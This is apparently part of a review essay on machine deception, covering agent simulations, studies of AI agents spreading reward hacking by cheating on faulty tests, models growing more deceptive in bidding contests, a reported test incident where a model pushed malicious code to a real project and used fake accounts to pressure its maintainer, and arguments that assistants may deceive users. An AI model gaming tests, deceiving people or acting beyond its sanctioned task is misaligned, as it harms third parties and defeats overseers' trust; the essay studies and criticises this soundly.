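The other example is WT.Social, a social network launched in 2019 by Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, where users could take down misleading material themselves. It gained about 400,000 registered users in its first two months but only about 100,000 more over the next three years. Wales later started a successor, Trust Café, which ranks posts by trusted members' votes of trustworthiness. The Media Leader's *Wikipedia co-founder announces Twitter rival 'pilot'* quotes him calling it a "small pilot project". WT.Social grew too slowly to provide evidence that this kind of checking works on a large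 scale, though its slow growth doesn't show that the checking fails.

There is better evidence that individual punishment works among people. In the human experiments that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses for comparison, players contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round when they could pay to punish each other. When language models played, the same option slightly lowered contributions, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games where players can punish and reward each other. The models in these experiments were small or are now old, so current ones may behave differently. Still, mutual policing that works for people may not work for AI agents.

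### Do machines learn to deceive from each other?

The 2021 paper says its results show a risk that machines will adopt deception through social interaction. The simulation can't really show this, because its agents are built to copy whichever strategy scores best. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI agents pick up bad behaviour from each other.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. They could submit honest code anyway, report the problem, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code to produce the answer the faulty test required.

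When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

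This is good evidence that AI agents can learn misconduct from each other. Agents in the 2021 simulation copy strategies that succeed, whereas most agents in Vaid's experiments copied even a cheat marked as rejected, though accepted cheats spread considerably more. One reason may be that agents learned from the record how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. The habit was also less durable than a change of strategy in the simulation. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

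Cheating is not necessarily deception, either. An agent that games a test may intend someone to believe that its code is correct, or it may just be doing what gets code accepted. Vaid measured what the agents submitted but not what they intended anyone to believe, and the agents' teammates could read the cheating code in the shared record.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing deception itself. They had language models compete for contracts by describing their abilities to a client, also a language model. Another model, which had been given the bidders' true abilities, counted the false claims. After a session, each bidder reviewed what it and its rival had done and rewrote its own instructions. Without explicit permission to deceive, GPT-5 went from deceiving in 64% of its turns to 78%, and its win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

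These models deceived more after interacting, but they had not learned deception from scratch. Before any revision, every model already made at least one false claim in at least 84% of sessions. They also learned from their own results against a rival, which is not quite the copying of successful neighbours that the 2021 paper describes. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", one that rivals cannot displace once it is established, but they allowed only one round of revision, too few to show this.

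### AI agents as investigators

Sarkadi and colleagues hope that AI, though it helps cause the problem, will also help solve it. They suggest that agents capable of complex reasoning could work as editors and investigative journalists, or assist the people who do. Such agents would first have to understand deception, because "it takes one to know one". They would also need to argue, explain their reasons and answer to the community they served.

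The authors contrast this with systems that look for outward signs of lying. They think such systems are prone to Othello's mistake. Othello suspected his wife of infidelity, and when his disbelief made her desperate, he took her desperation as proof of guilt. The unintended deception of the 2019 model is a similar failure.

The simulation can show that skilled deceivers are dangerous, but it can't test the proal that skilled AI investigators could neutralise them. In the model, a deceiver's chance of being caught depends only on the deceiver's own skill, so making the interrogators cleverer would change nothing.

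Vaid's experiments include a simple AI investigator, a reviewing agent that read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, although the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. An AI editor may therefore need to remove a bad contribution rather than just label it, but Vaid has not yet tested whether removal works.

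Warnings from ordinary team members helped more, provided they came early enough. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated when the record marked the cheat as accepted. This partly supports the 2021 paper, since agents checking each other did help, but it also shows that a mistaken central approval can undo that benefit.

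Better public information may reduce the need for investigators. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language-model agents shared a natural resource they could use up, and some deceived others even without explicit permission to lie. When the agents received information about the resource's current state, they lied less and depleted it more slowly.

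## When a machine may deceive, and what the public accepts

In *Artificial liars* (2000), the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi predicted that computer agents would deceive people in war, commerce and fraud, but also "for goodwill and in our interest". He distinguished three cases. An agent may deceive others for the person it represents, as when a seller's program tells buyers whatever the seller wants them to hear. It may also deceive on its own initiative, or deceive the person it represents, perhaps for that person's good.

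The cases can overlap, because an agent might decide for itself to mislead a third party for its principal's benefit. But the differences affect who is to blame, since a principal may know nothing about a deception they didn't order.

Deceptive AI agents might be used in security, negotiation, simulation and protecting users, and each use raises different questions. McBurney has co-written models relevant to the first three, but modelling a deception does not imply endorsing it.

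### Security

Two posts on Vukutu, probably by McBurney, come closest to approving of deception, though they are about human spies. *XX Foxiness* (2012) admires the British operation that caught every German agent in Britain during the Second World War and executed them or turned them into double agents. Many of the double agents invented sub-agents, and together they helped persuade German commanders that fictional armies in Scotland and south-east England were about to attack Norway and Calais. Britain could read most of Germany's coded messages, so it knew whether the deception was working.

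The post also describes a case in which the British were better off not knowing something. Johnny Jebsen, an officer in German military intelligence, was secretly talking to them about defecting. He told them who Germany's agents in Britain were, although the British tried to stop him. They couldn't be sure of his loyalty, and if they left an agent in place, he could infer that the agent was already working for them.

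A post from about 2009, *Epistemic modal logic at the CIA*, makes a similar point about Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector whom some CIA officers considered a plant. It argues that the CIA had to decide what to believe about Nosenko, what to let the KGB think it believed, and what to do. Accepting him quickly would have looked insincere, while rejecting him would have suggested that the CIA also rejected his claim that the KGB had no part in President Kennedy's assassination. So the years of harsh questioning, followed by a public welcome, may have been a signal unrelated to what the CIA really thought. This is speculation that would be hard to test, because it fits the facts whichever view the CIA held.

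In the car-sale model, Donald considers only what a buyer will infer from his answer. The posts add that a spy agency must also consider what its own reactions reveal. A company that finds an intruder in its network has the same problem, because shutting the intruder out reveals that the company has noticed. Neither post applies this idea to machines, and someone who approves of deceiving Nazi Germany may not approve of deceptive software.

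McBurney's co-authored work on computer security is mostly about concealment. *Playing Hide-and-Seek* (2014), by Chapman, Tyson, McBurney and two others, treats security as a game on a network. A hider conceals objects at some of the network's points, and a seeker is penalised for every link she follows until she has found them all. The hider may be an attacker covering his tracks or an administrator protecting vulnerable machines.

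A hider who doesn't know where the search will start is safest choosing places at random, but real hiders favour some places over others. Chapman and colleagues tested a seeker who remembered where the hider had hidden objects before. With one object and 100 places, memory helped notably only when the hider was about 45 times as likely to pick his favourite place as any other, which by the paper's formula means using it nearly a third of the time. With 50 objects, the seeker had to know nearly all of the favourite places before she did noticeably better than by wandering at random.

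The authors add that a hider may act "with deceptive intent", leaving a false pattern for the seeker to learn. They don't simulate this directly, but in their last experiment the seeker doesn't know how many objects the hider has placed by habit and how many at random, and her memory doesn't help her. They reasonably infer that planted patterns would be at least as confusing. They also call good hiding strategies "extremely desirable" for an administrator who has to place services in risky parts of a network, though this endorses only hiding things from attackers, not lying to them.

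Castelfranchi's *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* points to secure databases that give unauthorised users a false answer or cover story, because a refusal can itself reveal a secret. If a database answers most questions about ships' cargoes but withholds the cargo of one ship, the user learns that its cargo is sensitive. This is probably the easiest kind of machine deception to defend, since an intruder has no right to the information. Its main danger is that the system may misclassify an honest user as an intruder and give false information to someone who relies on it.

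### Negotiation

Castelfranchi's example from negotiation is an agent that bids for its principal in an online auction. Nobody would want it to open by offering the most the principal would pay. He concludes that ordinary bargaining "must be deceptive".

This stretches the word "deceptive", because a low opening bid meets the 2019 definition only if the buyer intends the seller to conclude, falsely, that the buyer won't go higher. Sellers generally know that opening bids are low, so the buyer may just be keeping its limit private. An agent that says "my client cannot pay more than £5,000" when the client can pay £8,000 is lying, and the custom of haggling excuses that less than it excuses a low bid.

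The rules of a sale can also remove the reason to mislead. Suppose a buyer thinks a painting is worth £100 and the highest rival bid is £80. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the buyer would get the painting for £80 by bidding either £100 or £85, but would lose it by bidding £70. Castelfranchi asks how engineers could design rules that reduce the incentive to lie. McBurney has worked on the design of such rules and co-wrote a review of the field with Steve Phelps and Parsons in 2010.

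In the car sale, McBurney and his co-authors modelled a seller cheating a buyer, and they presented this as a danger. Castelfranchi's case is more sympathetic because he has buyers in mind. Sellers usually know more about what they are selling, and he hopes that agents could reduce buyers' disadvantage. An agent could do much of that honestly, by checking a car's history or comparing prices.

### Simulation

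Among the uses of deceptive agents, McBurney has most clearly supported simulation, in the 2019 and 2021 papers he co-wrote. Sarkadi, writing alone in 2024, proposes extending this into a framework, DAMAS, that would help intelligence analysts explain suspected deceptions. Analysts already list rival explanations and test each against the evidence, but this is slow and mentally demanding.

Deceiving simulated agents is easy to justify as long as nobody outside the simulation can be deceived. A July 2026 test showed how this can go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the anti-hacking safeguards on Anthropic's general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of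 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

AISI (2026) describes the worst of these in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The legal news service Out-Law reported that the maintainer spotted the code and refused it, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, so this is Castelfranchi's second case, in which an agent deceives on its own initiative.

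It is hard to excuse the model on the grounds that it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation and found that the model did often reason this way, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies. Researchers who build deceptive agents for study therefore need to isolate them, because they can't rely on an agent to recognise who is real, or to hold back when it does.

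### Protecting users

Castelfranchi thinks a personal assistant "should probably deceive us" at times, to protect our interests against our short-term preferences. He compares this to a doctor saying little about a drug's side effects to avoid discouraging the patient, and to health advice that plays down how often a contraceptive fails.

Will Bridewell, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and the philosopher Alistair Isaac made a broader case for prosocial deception, which is meant to benefit its target or society. They set it out in the chapter *White Lies and Silver Tongues* and discussed it with Gizmodo in 2017. They use "deception" without moral judgement for any act intended to mislead. Much of it helps people get along. For example, someone might feign interest in a colleague's football team out of real interest in the colleague. Bridewell and Isaac argue that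 robots that work closely with people will need the same social skills.

On their account, such a robot needs a theory of mind, standing norms such as "be truthful" and "be polite", and ulterior motives, which are goals that can override those norms. Whether its deception is ethical depends largely on whether it can tell good ulterior motives from bad ones.

Isaac's most persuasive example is a murderer who demands to know where his intended victim is. A robot that can't lie can only stay silent, while one that can lie could send him the wrong way. This is a strong argument against banning every machine lie. However, the robot deceives the attacker to protect somebody else, so the example does little to justify an assistant deceiving its own user.

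Even a kind lie can make a user less willing to believe a machine. *Prosocial Lies* (Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer, 2015) distinguishes benevolence-based trust, which is confidence that someone means well, from integrity-based trust, which is confidence in what they say. In the paper's experiments, prosocial lies increased the first but reduced the second. Levine has since explained that a person who learns of a kind lie may still expect help from the liar but will be less inclined to believe them. This makes kind lies a poor choice for an assistant whose main job is to provide information.

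Bridewell answers a related worry by saying that nobody is forced to believe a robot, since people normally weigh what they hear before accepting it. Truth-default theory holds nearly the opposite, and if it is right, users will seldom catch a well-meaning lie in time to reject it.

Levine also suggests judging a lie by whether the person told it could still use the truth. Most people would say that a lie about a bad presentation benefits the speaker if the speaker can no longer improve it or learn from the truth. Castelfranchi's contraceptive example fails this test, because someone who knows how often a method fails can take extra precautions. The doctor's silence also fails if the patient could have watched for the side effects. People can act on most of the things they ask an assistant about.

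The argument for deceiving users comes from Castelfranchi, Bridewell and Isaac. In his workshop call in 2020, McBurney allowed that deceptive AI might have benefits, but that does not amount to endorsing their argument.

### What people say they accept

Public attitudes seem to depend on what the machine deceives people about. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) describes a survey by a team that included Malle and Phillips. Participants accepted a robot lying about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not a robot deceiving people about its own capabilities.

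The survey closest to McBurney's work is *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (2023), by his frequent co-author Sarkadi with Peidong Mei and Edmond Awad of the University of Exeter. They asked 424 people in the United States about five workplace stories, whose deceivers were a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, a drug company's spokesperson and a government's spokesperson. Some participants read about human deceivers and others about AI ones. In one version the deception benefited the participant at someone else's expense, in another the participant was deceived, and in a third the participant was not involved.

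A rule against lying would not stop the marketing agent, for instance, because it never says anything false. It finds that many people think a quarter is more than a third, and designs a special offer to exploit the mistake.

Participants rated from 0 to 10 how morally permissible the behaviour was. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, AI deceivers scored 0.02 points higher than human ones, with a standard error of 0.18. Neither benefiting from the deception nor being deceived made a detectable difference. Trust in the deceiver and willingness to use its services were also about the same for AI and humans.

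This result limits how large the difference between people's judgements of humans and machines is likely to be, though it can't prove that they judge the two equally. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.33 to 0.37, so a gap of a whole point is unlikely among these participants. But this is an average over five stories, so harsher judgements of an AI lawyer, for example, could have cancelled out more lenient judgements of an AI secretary.

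The one clear difference between AI and human deceivers was that participants held the beneficiary less responsible when the deceiver was an AI, by 0.53 points (p = 0.006). The difference remained significant after a standard correction for comparing AI with humans on six outcomes. One possible reason is that the AI stories also had a developer to blame. The authors also say that participants placed less responsibility on the AI than on the human deceiver, but that difference (−0.30, with a standard error of 0.18) was not statistically significant.

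The paper also states that politically conservative people trusted deceivers more, but its table contradicts this, giving an effect of −0.04 with a standard error of 0.06. The table does show that people who were more religious trusted deceivers more. However, they also gave higher scores on the other six measures, including how much to blame the deceiver, so they may simply have tended to choose higher numbers.

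The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers recruited 810 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, but only 424 passed the attention checks and finished. These participants were not representative of the country. The paper's regression figures imply average scores of about 7 out of 10 for both the permissibility of the deception and trust in the deceiver, which seems high given that the stories describe the agents as misleading people. The comparison between AI and humans is more reliable than these averages because the researchers randomly assigned participants to one or the other.

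### What people do when a machine can cheat for them

People's attitudes to a story may not reliably predict what they do when their own money is involved. Köbis, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Rahwan also organised the 2020 workshop with McBurney and Sarkadi.

In the first two studies, participants watched ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. The results were almost the same in both studies.

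| How the rolls were reported | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

More people asked for cheating when they could do so less explicitly. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without feeling that they have told one. The figure for the dial rests on a somewhat strict standard, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest, but the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the exaggeration instead.

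They then had people write instructions in ordinary language, for either a human or a language model. In the die-roll task, people did not ask machines to cheat noticeably more than they asked humans to. Across this task and a similar one about tax evasion, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.

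Warnings reduced the cheating, but a general reminder about honesty did much less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. Developers can't write a ban like that for every possible task. The four models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Current ones may refuse more often, but GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and responded best to the warnings.

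These experiments make the 2023 finding about blame more worrying. If people ask for more cheating when they can give vague instructions, and others then blame them less because a machine did the deceiving, conscience and concern for their reputation will both restrain them less. The two studies measured these effects separately, so nobody has yet shown that one reinforces the other. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let people claim ignorance of what the machine will do, and always letting them do the task themselves. In the later studies, 74% said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future.

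None of this establishes when deception is right. Participants in the 2023 survey may have approved of an agent because it was doing its job well, which is little evidence about whether the job should exist. Sharkey and Sharkey, whom Sarkadi, Mei and Awad cite, argue that deception should be judged by its harm to society, not by its benefit to the deceiver or its client. The tax experiment shows how a lie can benefit one party and harm another. The tax went to the Red Cross, so every successful lie took money from a charity that had no say. People also preferred dishonest agents when Köbis and colleagues let them choose an agent by its record in the die-roll task. A developer who relied on customer demand to decide what was acceptable would therefore have a reason to build machines that cheat.
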